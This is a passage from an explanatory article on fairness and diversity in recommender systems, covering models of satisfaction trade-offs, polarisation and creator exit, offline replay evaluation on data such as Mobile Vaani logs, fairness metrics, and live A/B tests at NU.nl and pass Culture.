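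Strict policies reduce satisfaction disproportionately more than mild ones, because an optimal ranking first makes the changes that reduce it least. C already gets 14% of hearings under the order A-B-C, so a floor at that level loses no liked hearings. Raising the floor from 14% to 20% loses about 1.6 liked hearings per percentage point, and raising it from 20% to a third loses about 4.4 per point. A target is also less strict if the platform has longer to meet it. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of a news site with more sports readers at weekends and more political readers during elections. Over a longer period, the site can give each topic much of its exposure when people want it.

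The loss in user satisfaction also depends on how much users' tastes differ. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) illustrates this with two items. Suppose half the users get a satisfaction of 0.9 from the first item and 0.1 from the second, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Recommending everyone their favourite also treats the two items equally, so fairness doesn't reduce satisfaction. If all users instead have the first group's tastes, the strictest version of the paper's fairness rule requires the platform to recommend each item half the time. Average satisfaction then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44%.

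Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of items and two types of user with opposite preferences. The worst-off user loses steadily less satisfaction as the population approaches an even split between the two types. They found the same pattern in a prototype recommender for scientific preprints, where fairness to papers reduced satisfaction more in groups of readers with similar interests.

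A politically divided audience may therefore make fairness between viewpoints cheap, but variety within each list more expensive.

Greenwood and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a fairness rule sends the least popular items to users whose tastes are unknown. This can happen even if the algorithm is designed to protect the worst-off user. The reason is probably that the algorithm estimates that newcomers have almost no preference between items, so it predicts that an unpopular item will barely reduce their satisfaction. In the preprint data, readers with little history got poor recommendations, but fairness rules did not make those recommendations worse on average.

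### Opinions that follow the feed

So far, users' tastes have stayed fixed. De Pasquale and colleagues set out a simple model in which the feed changes them. A user's opinion is a number x between 0 and 1. The platform shows content with a stance r, also between 0 and 1, and the opinion moves part of the way towards it:

new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

A platform that optimizes for engagement shows r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.86 and 0.14 after ten rounds, and to 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to almost 1, the largest possible.

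The diversity policy replaces a fraction ε of recommendations with ones whose stance is drawn at random. With ε = 0.2, the first user sees an average stance of 0.9 and the second sees 0.1. Their opinions settle near those values instead of 1 and 0, unless a run of unusual draws moves a user's opinion past 0.5.

The model takes engagement to be proportional to x × r. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users over 30 rounds, repeated this 200 times, and found that raising ε reduced both polarisation and engagement. The long-run loss can be estimated from the two users' engagement scores. Without the policy, the scores are 1 × 1 and 0 × 0, an average of 0.5. With ε = 0.2, they are 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, an average of 0.41, which is 18% lower.

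The product x × r is a strange measure if 0 and 1 stand for opposing views, because a user at 0 who sees content they fully agree with scores zero. It makes more sense if x means interest in a topic. The loss is also 18% if agreement counts at both ends, since x × r + (1 − x) × (1 − r) is 1 without the policy and 0.82 with it.

The assumption that people engage only with content they agree with matters more. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. If users engage with content they oppose k times as much as with content they support, the loss in engagement becomes 18% × (1 − k). The loss is 9% when k is 0.5 and zero when k is 1. When k is above 1, the diversity policy raises engagement, though users might still enjoy the feed less.

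In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) simulate users who like, dislike or ignore each item, and watch it for a time that depends on their opinion. Populations that started out neutral were more likely to polarise, while those that were already polarised did not become more so. When only a few stances were available, adding neutral content reduced polarisation, and so did recommending items that were popular with everyone. What a manager gains in return for lost engagement therefore depends on the audience's initial opinions and the available content.

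Random recommendations also lose a lot of engagement for the variety they add. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest choosing items that express a new viewpoint but suit the user in other ways, such as an opposing article about the user's own town. This should add the same variety with less loss of engagement. However, varied lists may do little to reduce polarisation if people mostly talk to friends who agree with them.

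### Creators who leave

In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) study creators who leave for good if their audience is too small. Their simplest example has six users and three creators, and each creator needs two users per period to stay. A user's reward is 2 minus their distance from the creator in taste.

Matching each user with their best creator gives the first creator three users, the second two and the third one. With one set of distances, the total reward is 10.2. The third creator then leaves, which reduces their user's reward from 2 to 0 and the total to 8.2 in every later period.

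The platform could instead move one user from the first creator to the second, and another from the second to the third. Each of these users gets 0.9 instead of 1.1. All three creators stay, and the total is 9.8 in every period. The cumulative total under this policy is lower after one period but higher after two, at 19.6 compared with 18.4.

In simulations with a few popular topics and many niche ones, the far-sighted policy kept 42 creators on average, against 34 for the best-match rule. Average welfare rose from −5.7 to −3.4, on a scale where 0 is the best. The far-sighted policy also did better in simulations built from film ratings and Twitter follower data, though some of the users who had been best off became worse off. The sacrifices were smaller relative to average welfare when the value of extra recommendations fell quickly, because a slightly worse fifth item then matters little.

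The gain in total reward isn't always worth the loss to a user. In another of the paper's examples, saving a creator raises total reward from 5.4 to 5.5 but lowers one user's reward by 0.8.

These results assume that the platform knows every user's tastes, that tastes and quality don't change, and that no new creator replaces one who leaves. Unlike an exposure floor, which protects every creator, the policy protects only those whose departure would hurt users enough, so it isn't a fairness rule in the usual sense.

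In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. Creator 1 is worth 0.9 to each user in the large groups. Creator 2 is worth 0.9 to each user in the small group, 0.4 to each in one large group and 0.1 to each in the other. Creator 3 is worth almost nothing to anyone. A creator with less than about 10% of the audience will probably leave. If creator 2 leaves, the small group is left with creator 1, who is worth only 0.2 to each of them.

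A floor of 12% gives each creator about an 88% chance of staying. The table is based on the assumption that creators with 12% stay and those well below 10% leave. De Pasquale and colleagues also consider a minimum of opportunity, which guarantees each creator exposure in proportion to how relevant their content is to users.

| Policy | Total value at first | Total value later | Later value to each user in the small group |
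|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 189 | 182 | 0.2 |
| Exposure floor of 12% | 159 | 159 | 0.9 |
| Opportunity minimum that gives creator 2 12% | 181 | 181 | 0.9 |

De Pasquale and colleagues describe the large groups' loss of satisfaction under the floor as modest next to the small group's gain. Across all 210 users, though, the total loss always exceeds the total gain, mainly because the floor sends 25 people to creator 3. The opportunity minimum keeps creator 2, and its gains almost equal its losses. A manager might still want the floor for reasons other than user satisfaction, for example if creator 3 were the only source of some viewpoint.

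### Creators who make less

Most creators can also respond by making more or less. In the model of Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, each creator chooses how much to produce, at a cost, and receives a share of the audience proportional to

amount produced × exp(β × match with the user)

The higher β is, the more closely the ranking follows relevance, and at β = 0 it ignores relevance. Yao and colleagues prove that, for an audience with uniform tastes, raising β always increases user satisfaction but, beyond some point, always reduces total production.

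Take one user and two creators, one with a match of 1 and the other with a match of 0. Let each item cost as much to make as a tenth of the user's attention is worth. When neither creator can do better by changing their output, the results are:

| β | User satisfaction | Total items produced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

When recommendations depend almost entirely on relevance, both creators produce less, because the better-matched one gets the audience anyway and the other can't win it by producing more. When relevance has no weight (β = 0), they compete on quantity alone. Yao and colleagues found the same trade-off between relevance and output in simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, including one based on film ratings.

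The model doesn't cover whether users eventually suffer from the lower output. Its satisfaction measure stays the same if all creators halve their production, so the platform has to decide separately how much to value extra content. Yao and colleagues gave each unit of content half the weight of a unit of satisfaction, and a less relevance-driven ranking then improved the combined score by more than 20%. With a weight of zero, there would have been no reason to change the ranking. Losing half of all new messages could be serious on a small platform like Mobile Vaani, but viewers might not notice a similar loss on a video platform with more suitable videos than anyone can watch.

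The model also holds each creator's topic and quality fixed, so it overstates the value of the extra production if creators who compete on quantity start making worse videos. In the simulations, the best rankings involved the most experimentation with users who liked many creators about equally and little with users who had narrow tastes, whereas a uniform exposure rule treats both groups the same.

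### Audiences that grow

Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025) model a platform whose numbers of creators and viewers can grow or shrink in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*. Creators join when they get more exposure, a larger group of creators produces better top content, and satisfied viewers bring in more viewers. A greedy policy recommends whatever is best today. A look-ahead policy estimates how many creators and viewers each choice would lead to, and picks the choice with the best results at that future size.

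One of the paper's examples has a single group of viewers and two groups of creators. The first group's content is worth 1 and never improves. The second group's is worth 0.9 but gets better as the group grows. The greedy policy sends everyone to the first group. Once the populations have settled, satisfaction per viewer depends on the share of recommendations that go to the second group:

| Share to the second group | Satisfaction per viewer |
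|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.994 |
| 25% | 1.000 |
| 50% | 1.056 |
| 100% | 1.500 |

A cautious trial at 10% would show a loss, and running it longer wouldn't help, because the second group never gets large enough to make up for its lower starting quality. The best policy sends everyone to the second group, which is as unequal as the greedy policy. The example therefore supports investing in creators with room to improve, which may or may not mean sharing exposure fairly.

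Kiyohara and colleagues prove that the greedy policy performs best within a family of policies that mix greedy and random recommendations, if quality and participation grow linearly and at the same rate for every group. Spreading exposure helps when growth differs between groups or levels off. When growth levels off, the tenth creator in a small group may add much more than the thousandth in a large one. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a related pattern on a job-matching platform, where users with very few matches were much more likely to leave, and extra matches did little to retain those who already had several.

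In simulations with 20 groups on each side and artificial data, the look-ahead policy did best, and even random recommendations beat the greedy policy. With preferences estimated from KuaiRec, a dataset of short-video viewing, the greedy and look-ahead policies roughly tied, a mixture of the two did slightly better than either, and greedy beat random. Population growth was simulated in both cases, so the KuaiRec result does not show what creators actually did.

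### Whether the trade-off lasts

The best argument for a lasting trade-off is that adding a constraint cannot improve an optimum, even over the long run. A platform that correctly maximised satisfaction over ten years would already protect any creator whose departure would reduce satisfaction more than keeping them would. Adding a fairness rule could only lower satisfaction or leave it the same. In all these models, fairness raises satisfaction only in comparison with a short-sighted ranking. The argument is strongest for large platforms, where most creators would stay anyway and viewers have plenty of substitutes for those who leave.

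The best argument for an exposure floor is that real platforms are often short-sighted and may not be able to predict which small creators will matter. A floor is a crude rule, but it doesn't require that prediction. If creators leave when their exposure falls below some threshold, a small amount of exposure can keep them on the platform. If tastes vary, some users will hardly mind being shown their work. Mladenov and colleagues' six-user example combines these conditions, and by the second period the policy's gains in user satisfaction make up for its initial loss.

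A simple inequality separates the two cases. Suppose a policy costs users L in every period, and from some point on prevents a loss of G per period. Over H periods, with a delay of d before the loss would have begun, the policy pays if

G × (H − d) > L × H

In the six-user example, L is 0.4, G is 2 and d is 1. If the third creator had only a 10% chance of leaving without the policy, the expected G would be 0.2, and the policy's gains would never make up for the satisfaction lost. The chance would have to exceed 20% for the gains to eventually outweigh the loss. The gains would also fall short if the creator were certain to leave but their fan had a nearly equal alternative, worth 1.7 instead of 0, because G would then be only 0.3.

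Three things therefore need measuring: how strongly creators respond to exposure, how much users lose when there is less variety, and how long the platform can wait. Researchers study the first in live experiments with smaller creators. The second depends on the variety that users would miss, which can't be measured by counting surviving creators.

The time horizon affects the apparent benefit as well as the cost. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used data from Amazon and Last.fm to simulate shoppers and music listeners, with recommenders regularly retrained on users' choices. At the end of the simulations, users who followed recommendations more often tended to have more varied consumption. But at any fixed rate of following recommendations, each person's variety fell over time under every recommender tested. A comparison only at the end would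 have suggested that recommendations were broadening people's tastes.

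## Tests on recorded data

Recorded data can replace some of the assumptions in these models with real behaviour. A platform's logs record who visited, what the platform played or displayed, and what people did next, but only for the ranking in use at the time. To test a different ranking, researchers have to work out or guess how people would have responded to it.

Much of the research on varied and fair recommendations relies on recorded data because live experiments are largely out of reach for academics, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys work on lists that match the mix of a user's past interests. In that field, 88% of studies tested methods on recorded data, 8% asked users, and one ran a live experiment.

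### Two kinds of replay

A replay test runs a new ranking rule over a log of past use. In the strict version, the log has to come from a period when the platform chose what to show at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used such a log from Yahoo's front page. They kept a recorded visit only if the new rule would have shown the article the visitor actually saw, and they counted the clicks in the visits they kept. Because the original choice was random, these visits are a fair sample, and their click-through rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate the rule would achieve with live users. The estimates agreed well with live tests.

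This method discards most of the data. With 20 articles to choose from, only about 50,000 of a million visits are usable. The method is impractical for long lists, since there are 205,320 ways to fill the top three places from 60 messages. News articles stay active for between a few hours and two days, and their click-through rates fall throughout, according to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014). A rule that learns as it goes can learn from only a twentieth of the visits in that short period, so the test underrates its ability to adapt.

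Moderators on Mobile Vaani did not order messages at random, so Muskaan and colleagues replayed only the traffic. They took the recorded calls, substituted the lists each policy would have produced, and counted which messages people would have heard. This kind of test can show how a policy divides attention, provided people keep calling and listening as before, but it does not measure how callers would respond to the new lists.

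### The Mobile Vaani results

The logs came from one district in rural central India, where a project used the platform to spread advice on the health and nutrition of mothers and small children. Over about 18 months, some 30,000 people made more than 2 million calls and listened to over 13,000 messages. For the test, Muskaan and colleagues kept 2,078 callers who had called more than seven times, pressed a key at least once every four minutes or so, and had tastes that differed clearly from the average. These callers make up about 7% of the total and do not represent the rest.

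The researchers tested the policies on one topic, the variety of mothers' diets, which had five aspects. The classifier was right 73.8% and 75% of the time in two of the five taste groups. It was right only 63.3%, 56% and 43.6% of the time in the other three, so the researchers left those out. The test used the settings described earlier, with hourly lists of ten messages, a horizon of 100 hours and a 5% floor.

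With five aspects, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.8, so the last column divides each result by that maximum.

| Ranking | Gini between aspects | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators' actual lists | 0.756 | 95% |
| Predicted preferences | 0.645 | 81% |
| Random order | 0.500 | 63% |
| Floor, weighted by rating | 0.328 | 41% |
| Floor, messages treated equally | 0.279 | 35% |
| Equal exposure, with or without rating weights | 0.061 | 8% |

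The moderators' lists were the least fair. Their Gini of 0.756 is what you would get if one aspect received about 96% of all listening and the other four about 1% each. The random order isn't neutral either, because aspects with more messages get more attention.

A 5% floor alone cannot explain all of the improvement under the floor policies. If the platform had started with the preference ranking's division of exposure, raised every aspect below 5% to that level and reduced the others in proportion, the Gini would still have been at least about 0.49. The floor policies also track what callers have heard and cap the number of places per aspect, which probably accounts for much of the rest of the improvement. A platform that added only the floor should therefore expect a smaller effect.

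All four policies also made individual lists more varied than random selection did. The moderators' lists and the preference ranking were unsurprisingly less varied than random selection, since neither took account of whether a list's messages came from the same aspect.

Under the floor, weighting by the moderators' ratings gave better-rated messages more exposure, as intended. The preference ranking gave highly rated messages no advantage, so callers may not have shared the moderators' idea of quality. The weights also helped under equal exposure, but a handful of messages received a very large share of attention because some aspects had only a few low-rated messages to fill a fifth of all listening time.

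### What a good fairness score can hide

The Gini of 0.061 doesn't capture this problem because it measures how evenly exposure is divided between aspects, not within them. Suppose one aspect has two messages and another has forty. If each aspect gets 20% of exposure, split evenly among its messages, the Gini between the two aspects is zero, even though each message in the first gets 10% and each message in the second gets 0.5%.

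Rampisela found that group averages also hid large differences among users. In one comparison, a group of 11 users and a group of 901 received recommendations of similar average quality. The Gini coefficient for quality was 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 across the 912 individuals.

Rampisela's thesis examines more than 29 measures of fairness to individual items, individual users and groups of users, but not to groups of items, such as aspects. Some measures gave near-perfect scores even when exposure was highly uneven. Two measures that both nominally run from 0 (fairest) to 1 gave very different scores to the same set of systems: 0 to 0.04 on one and 0.6 to 1 on the other. A platform could therefore claim to be almost perfectly fair by choosing the first. It helps to rescale a measure so that the fairest possible list scores 0 and the least fair scores 1, as in the last column of the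 table above.

Several measures that combine fairness and relevance in one number barely respond to changes in either, so Rampisela advises reporting the two separately. Rampisela also proposes using the recorded data to calculate the best achievable combinations of fairness and relevance, then measuring how far a recommender falls short of the preferred combination. This gives a platform manager a benchmark, but it still assumes that past interactions show what users like.

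### The "deviation from user satisfaction"

Muskaan and colleagues estimated how much callers lose under each policy by calculating the normalised root-mean-square difference between the messages' exposure under that policy and their exposure under the preference ranking. The two floor policies departed least from the preference ranking. Equal exposure departed most, even more than random selection.

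The calculation has no term for how much callers like each message, so it can't show whether they would be less satisfied with equal exposure than with a random playlist. Suppose the preference ranking gives three messages 100, 50 and 25 hearings, and a policy swaps the first two. The deviation before normalising is 41 hearings, however much callers like each message. If they like the first message with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.79, the swap reduces the expected number of liked hearings by 0.5. If the second probability is 0.20, the reduction is 30.

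As noted earlier, even an improvement counts as a loss. If callers like the first message more than the third, and the policy instead moves all 25 hearings from the third to the first, callers end up happier, but the deviation is 20.

Equal exposure probably did worse than random selection because some aspects had few messages. Under equal exposure, a few messages got many times the exposure they had under the preference ranking, and squaring the differences gives the most weight to the largest ones. Random selection spreads exposure over all messages, so no single message's exposure can differ as much. If this explanation is right, adding messages to the small aspects would reduce the deviation, even if callers' tastes stayed the same.

 

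### What callers might have done differently

In a replay of recorded traffic, the same people call and the same share of them reach the second message, whichever message comes first. This is a strong assumption on a phone line, because a caller who dislikes the first message can hang up. Muskaan and colleagues warn that people who hear views they oppose may disengage or turn hostile, though they hope the platform's culture of respectful debate guards against this.

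Hang-ups would also change the fairness results, because a policy can look fairer when people stop listening. In the earlier three-aspect example, the second hour's list was C-B-A, and 50 of 100 callers stayed for the second message. Suppose that 20 of those 50 instead hang up because they heard the unpopular C first, and that half of the remaining 30 reach the third message. Total hearings over the three hours then fall from 525 to 495, and the Gini improves from 0.063 to 0.040 because the lost hearings belong to A and B, which were ahead of C.

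Tests on recorded data also miss slower changes. Callers might come to enjoy a kind of message they had rarely heard, or learn to skip it. People who record messages might contribute more on an aspect once messages about it are played. The classifier would learn from these changes in behavior and adjust its predictions, which would change the lists again.

### Whether recorded behaviour reflects preferences

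Many other studies estimate how much a policy reduces user satisfaction by measuring the loss of accuracy. They hide some of each user's recorded choices and check how many of them appear in the lists the policy produces. If a fairness policy recommends an obscure film that the user never watched because no system had suggested it, the film usually counts as a mistake, even if the user would have loved it.

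Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked how far tests on recorded data can be trusted. They ranked recommendation models twice, once on the usual incomplete logs and once on much fuller data about what people wanted. For films, the fuller data came from 51 users of the site MovieLens, who stated their interest in a large pool of suggestions. For short videos, it came from the part of the KuaiRec dataset in which the Chinese platform Kuaishou had shown 1,411 people nearly all of 3,327 videos.

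For films that people were very interested in, and lists of ten, even the best version of the usual test ranked only about 65% of pairs of models in the same order as the fuller data, compared with 50% by chance. For the short videos, agreement was about 21% to 42%, so the usual test tended to rank the worse model higher. KuaiRec may be an extreme case. Parajuli and colleagues point out that they treated watch time as a rating and that the data did not preserve the order of events. Still, an accuracy loss of a few per cent in a test like this is weak evidence that users would notice anything.

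### Who bears the cost

Offline studies can still show how a policy affects different users, which an average hides. *Equity by Design?* (2026) found that guaranteeing exposure to producers reduced users' average utility by 10% to 30%, depending on the dataset, with lists of five or ten items. Utility here was calculated from relevance scores, not from users' reactions to the lists. Some groups of users lost more than others. As in the models, the loss is small if users' tastes vary enough. But a user has only one best match, and the other nine items in a list of ten are each a little less relevant, so the loss from moving exposure adds up down the list.

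The 2018 test by Leonhardt and colleagues used 100,000 ratings that about 1,000 people gave to 1,700 films. An algorithm replaced some of each user's top five predicted films with less common ones, which raised the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user from 1.6% to 60.5%. The researchers calculated each user's satisfaction from predicted scores, dividing the total for the new five films by the total for the original five. Inequality between users in this ratio, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.01% to 3.6%.

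Even a figure that small would result if half the users lost nothing and the other half lost about 13%. Inequality in the number of original films users kept, out of five, rose much more, from 0.2% to 20.1%, as some users kept most of their list and others lost most of it. The two results differ because a replacement can have nearly the same predicted score as the original. If five films with predicted ratings of 4.5 are replaced by five with 4.2, the user keeps none of the originals but 93% of the predicted satisfaction. This data doesn't measure how much of a loss, if any, the user would feel.

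New users might be especially vulnerable. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define exploration saturation as the point at which more novelty or variety no longer makes a user better off. They used film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and 19 million song plays by 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm. They generated lists for these users with four standard recommendation models and sorted the lists from least to most varied. They judged a list's usefulness mainly by whether it contained the item the user chose next.

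On Last.fm, usefulness fell steadily as variety increased under one model, but under another it rose at first and then levelled off. The MovieLens curves were flatter. Users with short histories reached saturation earliest, and Ayiku and colleagues conclude that pushing novelty equally for everyone could disadvantage these users.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. None of these users saw the lists. The researchers also didn't vary the amount of novelty, so a list may have been varied just because the model's estimate of the user's tastes was uncertain, which would also make it more likely to recommend things the user didn't like.

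Noise can also produce false saturation points, because a user's saturation point is defined as the first step up in variety at which their average usefulness fails to rise. If variety had no effect and the averages moved at random, half of all users would appear saturated at the first step and five-sixths by the second. New users' short histories make their averages noisier and more often tied at zero, and a tie counts as saturation, so these users would seem to tire of variety early even if they didn't.

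### Simulated users with real histories

Researchers can also simulate the reactions missing from the logs. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that use language models to estimate whether someone would click on a list that never appeared in the logs. In principle, a simulation can include the hang-ups and learning that a replay leaves out. But its results depend on the rules for the simulated users, which can determine the outcome in advance.

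The short-video study by Lu and colleagues, for example, uses a simulator that draws on real Kuaishou data, but a trained model supplies the users' reactions. A session ends early if the recommendations are unsatisfying or unfair. The new recommender kept simulated users for 17.8 interactions out of a possible 20, compared with 16.1 for its best competitor, and was also slightly fairer. Fairness lengthens sessions in this simulator by design, so the result doesn't show whether real viewers would stay longer.

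The same study's analysis of real viewing records is more informative. More than 90% of videos reached their peak within seven days, so a policy that makes up for missing exposure a month later may meet its target when hardly anyone still wants the video. For such content, platforms should probably balance exposure over days rather than months.

*The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on early exposure. In its model, everyone agrees on which creators are better, and each user follows a recommended creator only if that creator is better than everyone the user already follows. For example, an outcome is fair to the third-best creator if at most two others have at least as many followers. If the platform recommends creators in proportion to their popularity, a worse creator who gains followers early by luck can stay ahead of better ones.

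The proposed remedy is ordered pairwise comparison. The platform divides new users into equal groups and shows each group two creators, one after the other. Every pair appears in both orders, with a different group for each order. With three creators and six users, each creator is shown first to two users and gains both as followers. In the second round, the best creator gains both users who see them second, the middle one gains one, and the worst gains none. The totals are 4, 3 and 2, in order of quality. Showing each pair in only one order would favour whoever came first, since even a weak creator gains a follower who has seen nobody better.

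In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, every creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. The minimum was 57% under popularity-based recommendations and 58% under random ones. Users found good creators about as quickly as before. But the number of users needed grows quickly with the number of creators. A thousand creators form 999,000 ordered pairs, so the platform would need almost a million new users to give each pair even one.

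Jaoua and colleagues tested whether the method would help an established platform. They started from real MovieLens ratings of 100 film-noir titles, treating each film as a creator and its IMDb rating as its quality, and simulated all further choices. When they loaded less than 5% of the rating history, the method still gave fair outcomes more than 70% of the time. At 5.3%, its advantage had disappeared. With more history, it did worse than recommending by popularity, and this hurt the lowest-quality films most.

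Part of this follows from the rule that users never follow anyone worse than their current favourite. If everybody already follows the best and third-best creators, no recommendation can put the second-best ahead of the third. Real users are less consistent, so an established platform may have more room to correct past unfairness than the simulation suggests. The finding that users lose almost nothing is also less certain than it looks, because the satisfaction results in the test with real histories leave out the two rounds of comparison, when users are most likely to see creators they don't want.

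## Live experiments with more varied news and entertainment

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns live users to different versions of its system and compares what they do. Two such tests of more varied recommendations had opposite results. One method of adding variety raised the click-through rate by almost 3% on a Dutch news site, while a different method lowered it by more than a third in a French app for cultural activities.

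### A news site that removed similar articles

NU.nl is a free Dutch news site with a large sports section. Editors choose the top eight articles on its homepage. Software matches recent articles with what each reader has read before to fill the next five places, five more further down, and a separate page of 20 articles in the app. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) reports a two-week test in January 2025 that divided the site's users equally among four versions of this software.

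The control version did nothing to increase variety. An interleaving version took the best-matching article from each of the site's six topics in turn. Two more versions started with twice as many articles as they needed, such as ten for five places, and repeatedly dropped the one that most resembled all the others. One measured similarity by the words articles shared, giving rare words more weight. The other used BERT, a language model that turns each article into a row of numbers representing its content.

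| Version | Click-through rate | Average similarity within a list | Most common number of topics in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Interleaving topics | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Removing similar articles, by words | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |
| Removing similar articles, by BERT | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |

The BERT version gained 0.3 percentage points over the control, a relative increase of 2.6%, and its lead over every other version was statistically significant. Interleaving's average click rate was 7.5% below the control's, or 5.8% below when Verachtert and colleagues compared the two hour by hour to account for the time of day.

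Interleaving probably failed because it had five places to fill from only six topics, so almost every list had to include nearly every topic, and a reader's fourth to sixth choices were often irrelevant to them. Interleaving also did little to make the articles less alike, since general news, sport and culture could all carry a story about the same celebrity.

Removing similar articles is less drastic. If a football fan's ten best matches include six reports on the same game, a fan who skips the first will probably skip the rest, so dropping a few loses little and makes room for something else. Peng and colleagues modelled this situation, in which a user needs one good item, not five similar ones. The click data fit this explanation. General news made up a smaller share of recommendations under the BERT version than under the control, but a larger share of clicks.

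A higher click-through rate in a few places on a page doesn't necessarily mean more reading across the site. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test at Google News in which a better algorithm raised clicks on recommended items by 30%. The homepage's overall click-through rate did not rise, so the recommendations had apparently taken clicks from other parts of the page, although people visited the site 14% more often. Verachtert and colleagues report neither total reading nor return visits, so part of the gain at NU.nl could also be clicks taken from elsewhere on the page.

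They also surveyed some readers in March 2025. Everyone who opened the app's page of 20 recommendations got the BERT version for one week and the control version the next. After 20 seconds, a pop-up asked them to rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement that the articles were relevant was 3.69 with BERT and 3.38 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Average agreement that the articles offered a rich variety was 3.48 with BERT and 3.67 without it, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059).

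This is weaker evidence than the A/B test. The two versions ran in different weeks, so differences in the news could explain some of the result, and only about 180 of the 11,000 people who got the survey each week answered it. Still, there is no sign that readers found the varied lists less relevant. They also didn't notice the variety, perhaps because a change of topic is easier to spot than a change of subject within a topic.

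### An app that drew from a thousand activities

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a ten-day test on the homepage of the pass Culture app. The existing recommender served 137,188 users. Another 132,063 saw items that the determinantal point process described earlier picked from 1,000 candidates, based on both variety and each user's predicted tastes. The remaining 131,458 saw items it picked for variety alone.

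The click-through rate was 0.54% with the existing recommender, 0.34% with the taste-weighted selection (37% lower) and 0.29% with the selection for variety alone (46% lower). Both differences were significant at p < 0.001, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. The absolute rates can't be compared with NU.nl's, because the app offered up to 60 items while the news site usually offered five.

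Ibrahim and colleagues measured variety by scoring how new each recommendation was to the user. An activity earned 2.5 points for a new category (theatre, say, for someone who had only reserved books), 2 for a new type of venue, 1 for a new subcategory and half a point each for a new venue and a new genre. The average score rose from 3.13 to 3.51 (12.1%) with the taste-weighted selection and to 3.59 (14.6%) with selection for variety alone.

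That score describes the activities on display, not the ones people chose. If the activities they clicked on were, on average, as new to them as those on display, multiplying the click-through rate by the score gives the amount of novelty that users clicked on. That amount fell by 29% with the taste-weighted selection and by 38% with variety alone. To keep it from falling, the taste-weighted version would have needed the average score of clicked activities to rise by 59%. The scheme exists to widen young people's cultural habits, and a more varied display that they mostly ignore may do less for that aim than a familiar one with a few surprises.

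### Why one test gained clicks and the other lost them

The two tests gave up different amounts of relevance. NU.nl's software kept half of the articles it considered, so a list of five could include only articles from the reader's ten best matches. Verachtert and colleagues had tried larger pools, which rarely made the final list more varied. The pass Culture app kept 60 of 1,000 candidates (6%), and when it selected for variety alone, nothing ensured that the user's best match made the list.

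Predicted tastes made surprisingly little difference even in the version that used them. In a test without live users, average similarity between users and recommendations was 0.525 with the existing recommender, 0.399 with the taste-weighted selection and 0.381 with variety alone. Taking tastes into account prevented only about an eighth of the loss in relevance from selecting for variety alone. In live use, it prevented a somewhat larger share of the loss in clicks, and the diversity score was only 2% lower than with variety alone. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give predicted tastes more weight, which looks like the obvious next experiment.

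Placement probably mattered too. NU.nl kept the remaining articles ranked by how well they matched the reader, so the less familiar ones tended to appear lower down, where a reader who had already found something good would not have to pass them. Interleaving put a different topic in second place whether or not the reader cared about it. The pass Culture app sorts its selection by popularity, so a user's best match could appear anywhere in the list or be missing from it.

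The type of content may also explain part of the difference. Two reports on the same match are close substitutes, whereas a manga fan who has finished one volume may want the next. Users of pass Culture mostly reserve books and cinema tickets, and few choose theatre, circus or museums. A method that selects for different descriptions will recommend more of those less popular activities, whereas on NU.nl it could add plenty of variety just by removing repetition.

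Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The best evidence comes from NU.nl, where interleaving and the BERT version ran on the same pages in the same two weeks, and only interleaving lost clicks. That makes it unlikely that news readers simply like variety and pass Culture's users don't. But interleaving both searched further down the list of matches and placed the results higher, so we can't tell which change caused the loss. A test with pools of 10, 50 and 1,000 candidates on a single platform would help.

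### Why the forecast was too optimistic

Before the live test, Ibrahim and colleagues tried the same versions on the records of 10,000 users. The results correctly predicted the direction of the effects in the live test, but not their size.

| Version | Predicted relevance, in records | Click-through rate, live | Diversity score, in records | Diversity score, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-weighted selection | −24% | −37% | +23% | +12% |
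| Variety alone | −27% | −46% | +26% | +15% |

A small fall in the similarity between a user and an activity can mean a large fall in the chance of a click. If the chance of a click rose with the square of the similarity, the predicted losses of relevance would mean 42% and 47% fewer clicks, close to the actual drops. A platform could check for this by plotting past clicks against similarity before running a live test.

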